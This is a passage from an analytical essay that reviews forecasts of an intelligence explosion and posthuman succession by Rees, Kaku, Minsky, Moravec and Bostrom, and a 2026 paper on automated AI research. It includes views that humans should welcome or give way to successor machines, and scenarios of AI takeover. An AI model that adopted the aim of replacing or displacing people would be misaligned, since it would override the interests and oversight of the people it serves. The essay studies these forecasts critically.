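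By 2018 Rees was a little more definite. He told the Future of Life Institute that a takeover by AI would be "rather slower than many of the evangelists suspect", and that he worried far more about biological threats. He also didn't fully share the fear of machines running away and taking over. He argued that natural selection favoured aggression as well as intelligence, but computers are designed, so more intelligent ones need not be more aggressive. That is a reason to doubt one motive for a takeover, but it doesn't address a machine that does harm while competently pursuing a badly chosen goal, which his interviewer asked about next.

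Rees made his clearest statement in July 2026, in *Μάρτιν Ρις*, an interview with the journalist Manolis Andriotakis (2026) for the Greek newspaper Kathimerini. Asked whether we would ever reach the Singularity, he said he didn't believe so. He expected computers to keep getting more powerful, but said it was not at all obvious that they would interact with the real world in the way Kurzweil imagines, leading to the Singularity or to the destruction of everything. He called that pure science fiction.

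Rees has long pointed out that robots are clumsy, and in 2014 he said they couldn't tie your shoelaces or match a child at moving pieces on a real chessboard. That clumsiness would make it harder for machines to take over factories or rebuild cities. But an AI that improves the next AI would do much of its work in code and mathematics, which doesn't require physical dexterity. Rees's objection therefore applies more to how quickly machines could transform the physical world than to whether recursive self-improvement could begin.

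In the same interview, eighteen years after his first Edge answer, Rees rejected the Singularity but again forecast a posthuman future. He said that our distant descendants might spread through the galaxy and would be posthumans, in all probability electronic. He also said that very intelligent robots might eventually replace people.

### Whether he would welcome successors

The podcast The Trajectory released an interview with Martin Rees, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", on 1 August 2025, according to Podchaser's *Martin Rees* (2025). It is part of the Worthy Successor series, which asks what kinds of posthuman intelligence deserve to run the future. The programme's description, in The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, says he believes that humanity is a stepping stone to artificial minds that build successors of their own. It also says he thinks the true tragedy would be to waste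 the chance of a richer future, rather than to lose our species.

The title and description are the podcast's wording, and they concern whether humans should give way to conscious machines, not whether such machines will ever exist. His own answer in the Kathimerini interview was more hesitant. He told Andriotakis that we should welcome the robots' eventual dominance if they could appreciate the beauty of the universe even more than humans do, but that it would be very sad if they couldn't. He thought consciousness might be limited to beings with biological bodies, and said his views were still open.

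Rees openly acknowledges the limits of his predictions. Rees (2015), in *How soon will robots take over the world?*, calls scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than science fiction writers. In 2014 he cited an earlier Astronomer Royal who had dismissed space travel as "utter bilge" as late as the 1950s. He said in 2017 that he was "in no sense an expert" on AI. Overcoming Bias' *On the Future by Rees* quotes his warning that some of the greatest scientists fall into "unwise and overconfident diversification into other fields", and suggests that it applies to Rees himself. That seems a little harsh, since Rees hedges his dates carefully.

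### Michio Kaku

Kaku is a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York, known for his work on string theory and for his popular books and broadcasts. He interviewed more than 150 scientists for *Visions* (1997) and about twice as many for *Physics of the Future* (2011). A prediction in these books may be Kaku's own or an interviewee's. For example, the date of 2045 in his explanation of the Singularity is Kurzweil's, so listing both men as supporters of that date would count one opinion twice.

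Kaku's own timetable is slower. *Visions* places self-aware machines after 2050, and *Physics of the Future* discusses conscious machines in the last of its three periods, from 2070 to 2100. He suggests that once robots become about as clever as monkeys, their makers should fit a chip that shuts them down if they have murderous thoughts. He takes dangerous machines seriously, but assumes that people will see them coming and have time to act, which they might not in an intelligence explosion.

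Kaku is interested in merging with machines but sees an obstacle he calls the caveman principle. He argues that when modern technology conflicts with desires inherited from our ancestors, people follow the desires. People want to look good to one another and to meet face to face, so many might refuse to alter their bodies even if the technology worked. *The Future of the Mind* (2014) is more speculative and describes minds copied from brains and sent through space on laser beams. Even if this is consistent with physics, that doesn't tell us whether anyone will build it.

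In a CNN interview in August 2023, Kaku called chatbots glorified tape recorders, saying that they splice together things people have written and cannot tell true from false. He was judging the chatbots of that year, and that judgment is compatible with expecting conscious machines by 2100. The dates he predicted did not get closer between 1997 and 2011, and the CNN remark does not suggest that chatbots led him to expect a Singularity sooner.

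| Speaker and year | Claim | Date attached | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2008 | The posthuman era begins | Perhaps only centuries away | Possible |
| Rees in Nautilus, 2015 | Inorganic intelligence overtakes humans | Perhaps one or two centuries | Eventual; the date is only possible |
| Rees, 2017 | The world becomes posthuman | None of his own | Eventual, "almost certainly" |
| Rees to the Future of Life Institute, 2018 | Beings very different from humans exist | One to three centuries | Between possible and dated |
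| Rees to Andriotakis, 2026 | A Singularity of Kurzweil's kind happens | None | Rejected |
| Rees to Andriotakis, 2026 | Our distant descendants are posthuman, probably electronic | None | Eventual |
| Kaku, 1997 | Machines become self-aware | After 2050 | Possible |
| Kaku, 2011 | Machines become conscious | 2070 to 2100 | Possible |

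## What Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom said

Unlike Hawking, Rees and Kaku, who commented on AI from other fields, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec worked in it. Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT in 1959, and Moravec built robots that steer by sight at Carnegie Mellon University. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who became known for writing about superintelligence. Minsky never seems to have doubted that people could build thinking machines, but his predicted dates changed considerably. Bostrom has mostly avoided giving dates. Moravec's forecast is the easiest to check because he published a calculation.

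### Minsky's case for replacing the brain

Minsky (1994) answers the title question of his Scientific American essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* in its last paragraph: "Yes, but they will be our children."

Minsky's argument begins with medicine. Average life spans rose from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum has stayed near 115. Natural selection does little to preserve genes that keep people alive long after they have raised their children, and cells make too many kinds of random chemical mistakes for any simple repair system to catch. Minsky proposed replacing the parts that wear out. Engineers can hope to build hearts and muscles because they work as pumps and motors. The brain is harder to replace because someone who receives a different brain is no longer the same person.

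Minsky's solution was to copy what each part of a brain does and ignore most of the detail of how it does it. He argued that every biological system has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens in the smaller systems inside it, since otherwise brains would not work. A copy might still need a trillion components. Minsky wrote that a million construction machines, each building a thousand parts a second, would finish in minutes, and his arithmetic is right (about 17 minutes). But nobody had such machines in 1994. He expected them "in the decades to come" from nanotechnology, which aims to place individual atoms where engineers want them, but he didn't say how many.

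A rebuilt mind could also be much faster. Events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so Minsky imagined successors for whom half a minute would seem as long as a year. He also thought there was surprisingly little memory to copy. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments in which people never learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. These experiments tested memory for words, pictures and music, but Minsky admitted that nobody had a good estimate for skills such as skiing.

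Minsky had no patience with philosophers who say that machines will always lack some vital ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul. He thought their proofs all assumed from the start that machines lacked it. He believed computers were stupid because a program usually represents a problem in only one way and breaks down when that fails, whereas a person tries another way. This is a decent reply to the claim that machines can't, in principle, think. It also gives researchers something to work on, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how long the work will take.

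Minsky firmly forecast in the essay that people "will entirely replace" their brains, but he gave no date beyond "eventually". He described a different route from Good's, in which people turn themselves into machines part by part, and he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". The closest he came to an intelligence explosion was an assembly machine that copies itself every week. It would have a billion copies in less than a year, but none of them would be cleverer than the original.

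While writing the essay, Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences. At least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, and they asked whether living five hundred years would be boring. This worried him. His scientist friends, however, said they could use many centuries. The audiences' reaction is also a problem for his forecast, because people have to want new brains before anyone will pay to develop them, and his friends were not typical of the potential buyers.

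### Minsky's dates

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes two by Minsky. In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. By 1967 he was "convinced" that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1961 Minsky claimed only a possibility, but his 1967 statement is a forecast with a deadline, which was 1997 if a generation is thirty years.

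The most famous forecast attributed to Minsky is much bolder, but he probably never made it. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. If the quotation were genuine, a founder of AI research would have predicted an intelligence explosion by 1978. Sceptics also like the quotation, because nothing of the kind happened.

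There are good reasons to distrust the quotation. Minsky denied it when the article appeared and wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, also said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. According to Raphael, the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computer systems the whole time he was there. Yet Darrach's article describes the robot hurrying down corridors and pushing a block off a platform. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

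The same article reports that Minsky's colleagues called his timetable wishful and said "give us 15 years". Because this comes from the same reporter, it isn't independent support for a slightly slower forecast. The remark that computers might keep us as pets if we're lucky, which people still attribute to Minsky, also comes from that reporter. None of this belongs on a list of endorsements unless someone finds it in a better source.

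Minsky's own account of what he believed around 1970 is also questionable. He recalled agreeing with the AI pioneer John McCarthy that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying this is from 1981, after some disappointing years for the field. The recollection is hard to reconcile with his conviction in 1967 that a generation would be enough. He may have changed his mind in three years or remembered himself as more cautious than he had been.

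His statements about possibility hardly changed. In an earlier passage, quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, he argued that once machines came close to human intelligence, nobody should expect their progress to end there. He also said it was hard to tell how close that threshold was. In a November 2010 interview for NOVA, *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he said he saw no reason to doubt that people could make machines that do anything people do, since people are "very complicated machines".

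By then Minsky was complaining about the field. Wired News' *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003) reports a speech in which he said that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s" and that graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering robots. In 2010 he told NOVA that no machine could match the common sense of a four- or five-year-old. For example, he had heard of none that could answer a question that depended on knowing you can pull something with a string but not push it. When NOVA asked when true AI would arrive, he said everything depended on the economy, because universities had stopped expanding and companies wouldn't start projects that took ten years to pay off. He suggested that somebody might combine existing methods into an intelligent machine in the near future, or that it might be "two generations away". In an interview introduced in Danaylov's *Marvin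 Minsky on AI* (2013), he explained why he thought progress had stalled.

Shortly before AI progress became very fast, Minsky told NOVA that researchers who each believed in one magic method, such as "a new way to use statistics to solve all problems", were in a sense wasting their time. The progress came from the direction he doubted. The leading AI systems of 2026 came largely from one family of statistical methods, which trains very large neural networks on data, and they easily answer common-sense questions about string. Minsky was right that machines could acquire common sense, but he misjudged how and when this would happen.

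### How Moravec measured the brain

Moravec thought that AI researchers had too little computing power. He built robots that worked out distances from pairs of pictures, and in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for this. Doing the job of a whole nervous system therefore seemed much further out of reach. His adviser, McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed a theoretical breakthrough.

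To find out how fast a computer would have to be, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The calculation has four steps:

1. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one movement in an image.
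2. The retina sends the brain about a million such detections at a time, roughly ten times a second.
3. Matching it therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, which is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres and is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

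The multiplication is correct, but the last step, scaling from the retina to the brain, is rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is only 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina has to be about half a centimetre across. In a later version, which the Foresight Institute quotes, Moravec scales by weight instead. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, so the brain is 75,000 times as heavy, which gives 75 million MIPS. He rounds this up to 100 million.

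Scaling by the number of neurons instead of volume makes a bigger difference. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so the estimate for the brain would be one trillion instructions a second. Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This is reasonable if larger neurons do more computing, but nobody had shown that they do so in proportion to their size. His estimate also assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, which does one simple job.

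Moravec used chess to check his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But one third and one three-hundredth are also plausible, and no one had measured Kasparov's efficiency separately, so the match is weak support for the estimate.

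Because computing power was growing exponentially, even a large error in the estimate moves the date relatively little. If power doubles every 18 months, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by ten years. Moravec reported that AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, so they needed about 200,000 times more to reach 100 million MIPS. That takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would last until about 2016 if each took a year, 2024 if each took 18 months, and 2033 if each took two years. Moravec forecast that home computers would have 100 million MIPS "before 2030".

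In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec describes how his estimates changed over thirty years. His two books on the subject are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

| When he made it | Instructions a second for a brain | Machine | When it would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
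| Late 1970s | No new figure | A supercomputer | In about twenty years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

The first two forecasts depended on funding that never came, so they can't simply be counted as failures. Between the two books, the target became ten times harder and the budget ten times smaller, but the date hardly moved because the cost of computing was falling faster than Moravec had expected. Although he could be suspected of adjusting his calculations to keep the date, he gave reasons for each change, and the price of computing was on public record.

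### From computing power to human ability

Moravec knew that computers might not be able to think as soon as they were fast enough, but he believed they would be able to soon after. A chapter of *Robot* that he put online, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, opens with the claim that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power".

Moravec's evidence was the history of AI. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. He estimated that this was less than the power of a housefly's brain. After 1990 the power available to researchers began to double every year, and machines started to read print, recognise speech and drive across country. He concluded that the slow progress of the first decades was a poor guide to the future.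 He reports that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at a forecast of a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that is slowly flooding as computers improve. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social skill are on the peaks. This image helps explain why machines could beat a chess champion before they could clear a table. He expected the peaks to be under water "within another half century", or by about 2048.

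The economist Robin Hanson sent Moravec two objections. First, if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a government could speed it up by sacking most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers, which seems unlikely. Second, Moravec's examples, such as vision and speech, came from fields that many researchers avoided because they knew those fields lacked computing power. These researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where progress had been slow for a reason other than computing power.

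Moravec cheerfully accepted the criticism that his paper was a popular chapter. "I'm better at making up ideas than fighting for them," he wrote. He replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have made each of them a hundred times more powerful, worth about seven years of progress, but he thought the political fallout would have cut the field's funding by 90%. He also thought that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take enormous amounts of both computing power and accumulated knowledge. Later developments fit Moravec's view better than that of the researchers Hanson described, who thought progress was limited by knowledge. People now train programs on huge collections of text and pictures instead of typing in facts by hand, and this only became practical with much faster computers.

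Moravec's forecast of what happens afterwards is the strongest endorsement of a posthuman transition from any of the scientists so far. In *Superhumanism*, Platt summarises it as robots becoming as smart as people by 2040 and then displacing them as the dominant form of life on Earth. Moravec didn't mind this, and regarded the robots as humanity's "mind children", a phrase Minsky borrowed for his essay. Moravec made most of the claims in the full forecast, including a date, and expected machines to succeed us this century.

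### Hardware on sale

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card made mainly for video games, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. At its peak it performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. US prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so the list price is equivalent to about $1,000 when Moravec wrote his paper. That price doesn't include the computer the card needs, but 100 trillion operations a second became available for roughly $1,000 before 2030.

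The comparison isn't exact, because a graphics card reaches its peak only when thousands of small processors do the same kind of calculation at the same time, and Moravec had general-purpose instructions in mind. He had encountered this difference himself in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways to run his robot's mapping program on a machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays limited him to about 40 MIPS, only twice what the computer on his desk could do. Neural networks suit such hardware far better than his mapping program did.

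Moravec was right about the price of computing, but that doesn't confirm his estimate that a brain is equivalent to 100 trillion instructions per second. He derived that figure from the retina in 1998, and the sale of a graphics card in 2025 isn't evidence for or against it. Affordable machines are still far short of a brain's computing power if the right figure is a thousand times higher, but they passed it years ago if the figure is a hundred times lower.

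The link between computing power and ability is harder to judge. The gaming card does not provide human-level intelligence on its own, but Moravec never said that hardware would be enough without programs. Much more computing power did bring much more capable AI, as he had expected.

Moravec was wrong about who would pay for AI. In 1998 the largest supercomputers could already do a few million MIPS, but he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He therefore expected AI to wait for cheap computers. Instead, companies built data centres costing billions of dollars to train and run it. The reason is in his own paper, where he pointed out that robots, unlike animals, can copy what another has learned, so a factory could train a program on a machine a thousand times more powerful than the robots that would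 use it. A $20 million computer that trains a program for a million robots costs only $20 per robot. Had he applied this to his economic argument, he might have predicted that human-level AI would come from expensive machines before cheap ones.

### Bostrom's 1998 paper and its postscripts

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, sets out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. He isn't an engineer or a neuroscientist, and he took his numbers from people who were. For a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, he used Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second (10¹⁴). For an upper one, he multiplied the parts of the brain together:

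10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

The exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, but the inputs are so rough that the difference hardly matters. The upper estimate is a thousand times Moravec's. Bostrom thought the true figure couldn't be much higher. He thought it might be much lower, because neurons often fire in large groups, which suggests that many of them duplicate one another's work.

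The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 trillion operations a second. Bostrom extended Moore's Law from there and expected a supercomputer to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005, and another IBM machine, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed the upper one in 2018. He was a little lucky with the second, since he wrote in the same paper that Moore's Law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

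Bostrom had much less evidence for his software forecast. He planned to learn the brain's basic principles from neuroscience and imitate them, and he gave "a wild guess" that researchers would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, would be the right method, saying it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Engineers later used backpropagation to train today's AI systems, whose networks are vastly larger, without first finding out how the brain learns. Bostrom was right that a few learning rules and a lot of computing power could achieve a great deal, but he expected the rules to come from neuroscience.

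The paper also makes a modest argument for fast change. If engineers built an AI as clever as a person and never improved its program, but hardware speed doubled every 18 months, the AI would think twice as fast after 18 months and about a thousand times as fast after fifteen years. Bostrom calls this weak superintelligence, because the mind is faster but not otherwise better. He adds that AIs could copy skills from one another and help to design better AIs. Fifteen years of faster chips would give people time to follow what is happening, so an intelligence explosion would also require AIs that design AIs.

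Bostrom added four postscripts over ten years. In 2000 he thought hardware was progressing somewhat faster than expected, partly because IBM planned a machine for about 2005 that would do over 10¹⁵ operations a second. In October 2005 the fastest supercomputer ran at about a quarter of that speed. He noted then that supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure for the brain, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also described a project to simulate brain tissue in great detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200,000 times Moravec's estimate.

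In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, taking everything into account. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that one could also make a case against. The 1998 paper had given no probability, so this wasn't a retreat, though readers sometimes treat it as one. It's fairer to say that he had argued one side and then told readers what he believed. Someone who cites only the abstract will think he was much more confident than he was.

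Bostrom's paper also shouldn't count as independent evidence about the hardware, because its lower estimate is Moravec's. So is its explanation for AI's slow progress in the 1970s and 1980s, which Bostrom quotes at length. The two men belonged to the same small circle. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Bostrom (1998) told a mailing list that Moravec's paper had come out in the first issue of the Journal of Transhumanism, and invited readers to join the World Transhumanist Association. Muehlhauser found a similar pattern in a well-known collection of AI forecasts, where about 70% came from three groups, one of them a "tight-knit group of futurists" that emerged in the 1990s.

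### The simulation argument

Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, identifies Bostrom by his best-known idea, which he published in 2003. Because it involves posthuman civilisations running detailed simulations of their ancestors, it is easy to assume that Bostrom was predicting such civilisations. In fact he argued that at least one of three statements is true:

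- Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
- People with experiences like ours almost all live in simulations.

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, and *N* the average number of ancestral histories that each of these simulates. There are then *pN* simulated histories for every real one. If each history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is *pN* / (*pN* + 1). This is close to 1 unless *pN* is small, either because *p* is tiny (the first statement) or because *N* is small (the second).

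Bostrom's argument does not determine *p*. It is compatible with near-certain extinction, and he suggested spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over the three statements. Someone could be sure that we live in a simulation without thinking that a civilisation at our stage will probably become posthuman. Even if only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and each of those simulates a million histories, there are 10,000 simulated histories for every real one, so nearly everyone is simulated.

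The argument also assumes that a computer could run a conscious mind and that posthumans would have enough computing power to run a great many such minds. Both assumptions are about what is possible, and a reader who rejects either has no reason to accept that one of the three statements must be true.

### Four long-run futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts humanity's possible futures into four kinds. Humanity might go extinct, collapse and recover repeatedly without getting much beyond its present level, level off at or somewhat above that level, or become posthuman.

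He argues that the two middle scenarios become less plausible the further ahead one looks. Suppose, for illustration, that in each century humanity has a 5% chance of going extinct and a 5% chance of becoming posthuman, and that neither can be undone. The chance that humanity is still in something like its present condition is 35% after a thousand years and about 0.003% after ten thousand. Extinction and posthumanity always split the remaining probability equally. If the chances were instead 9% for extinction and 1% for posthumanity, the human condition would end just as soon, but nine times out of ten in extinction. Drastic change therefore becomes likely over time, but one needs other evidence to say which outcome is more likely.

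Bostrom takes extinction seriously. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who estimated a 30% chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries, based partly on a controversial argument about our position in history.

Bostrom's definition of the posthuman condition is also loose. A population of more than a trillion would be enough, and so would a life expectancy of more than 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare. More than a trillion people exactly like us, living on many planets, would therefore count as posthuman. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that posthumanity is likely in the long run may be accepting a much weaker claim than that machines will succeed us.

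### Speed in "Superintelligence"

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that superintelligence would lead to "explosive progress" in all scientific and technological fields (*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he called the step from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. He distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a quicker one.

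He analysed the speed with a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, its optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, the AI improves exponentially. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, growth can be faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the added difficulty offsets the added optimisation power and progress is steady.

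Bostrom's equation improves on Good's account, since Good said nothing about how long the rounds would take. The equation helps identify what the disagreement is about, but it can't settle it, because nobody has measured recalcitrance. Bostrom gave reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low near the human level. For instance, engineers might be able to add a lot of hardware quickly, or a system might be held back by a single missing insight. There are also reasons it could be high. For example, the easiest improvements may have been made first.

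Still, Bostrom was very unsure about the date. The book compares humans facing an intelligence explosion to children playing with a bomb and says that we have "little idea when the detonation will occur", in a passage quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. For timing, he relied partly on surveys of experts, including one he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) observes that he "rarely makes concrete predictions".

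### What Bostrom has said recently

As AI has improved, Bostrom has become more definite than he was anywhere in the 1998 paper. Al-Sibai reports that in a 2025 interview with the London Standard he said, "It's all happening now," and that the world appeared to be "on the track towards" AI as intelligent as humans. He was impressed by the speed of progress over the past several years. He gave no date, and the word "appears" leaves open the possibility that AI won't get there.

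In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how soon people should want superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and death. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes him as saying that one could say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who maintain that everyone dies if anybody builds it.

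A simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows how this works. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,000 years if people build it and it goes well, while a failure would kill her at once. Building it then increases her life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 96%. That threshold is so high mainly because of the 1,000-year figure, and a reader who doubts that figure should accept far less risk.

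Bostrom's models are more careful and account for safety research, quality of life and people's preference for benefits that come sooner. In many of them, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only people alive now. A note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors.

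The paper is about what people should do if they can choose when superintelligence arrives. It is not a forecast, and someone who gave superintelligence a one in ten chance of arriving this century could accept the whole argument. The mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the same essay Häggström, who is 58, wrote about his prospects of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe kills him, so he sounds more worried than Bostrom that superintelligence will come soon.

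## What leading AI scientists say in 2026

Many of the scientists who discussed an intelligence explosion in 2026 were building AI or had done the research behind it, whereas Hawking and Rees were commenting on a technology that other people might build one day. The main statements in 2026 were an estimate that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published in May, an open statement in July, and a paper in September. These are not fully separate opinions, because Clark also signed the open statement and co-wrote the paper.

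### The September paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Not all of them are AI scientists, since they also include a philosopher, an economist and several policy researchers. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy (CASP) published the paper, and the authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

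The paper defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition concerns the pace of AI research, so an explosion in this sense could happen without replacing anybody. The paper focuses on explosions driven by better software alone. Developers can use improved software immediately for further research, whereas better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

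The mechanism is the one Good described, with a workforce in place of his single machine. AI systems take over research tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper estimates the workforce's size from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. Today's leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that the AI systems match experts, cost no more to run than current ones, and use all the computers OpenAI runs its models on, including those that now serve customers.

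A bigger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The authors express the balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. This is roughly an attempt to measure what Bostrom called recalcitrance. The model behind it is

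d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β* + 1)

where *A* is the quality of the software, *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *r* is *λ*/*β*. The best-known number in the paper, a year of progress in about five weeks, follows in five steps:

1. The researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *λ* and *β* from the history of three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 and 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4.
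2. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace.
4. After 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as today. Getting there takes about 17 months.
5. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace takes a tenth of a year.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on *r*. If *β* stays the same and *r* is 1.2, the lowest of the three central estimates, the tenfold speed-up takes about two and a half years, and the software has to become roughly 90,000 times better instead of 370 times. If *r* is 1.05, the speed-up takes ten years and the software has to become more than 10¹⁹ times better, but it would probably reach its limits long before that. The 90% ranges for *r* are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and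 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which there would be no explosion.

The authors add that existing estimates of *r* may be too high. They come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some apparent software advances may have depended on that growth. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so they may instead be too low.

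Diminishing returns are one of several obstacles in the paper. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion. Training data could also run short. Models can learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, but in biology the feedback is slower and costs more. A few tasks that AI can't do could hold up all the rest. Finally, some processes take a long time. A large training run can last three months or more, so developers working within five weeks would have to improve existing models or find much quicker ways to train new ones.

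Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported for Axios that the authors call an explosion far from certain. The phrase is Olson's, but it is a fair summary. The authors write that "much uncertainty" remains, and that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They conclude that there is a coherent path to one that is "consistent with the existing evidence". Plenty of things that never happen are consistent with the existing evidence. How firmly they commit themselves varies a good deal from claim to claim:

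| Claim | How the authors put it | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research within a few years | "On track" | Dated, loosely |
| AI does all of it within a few years | "Possibly" | Possible |
| AI completes research projects that take people months, by mid-2028 | "Tentative extrapolations" suggest it | Possible, with a date |
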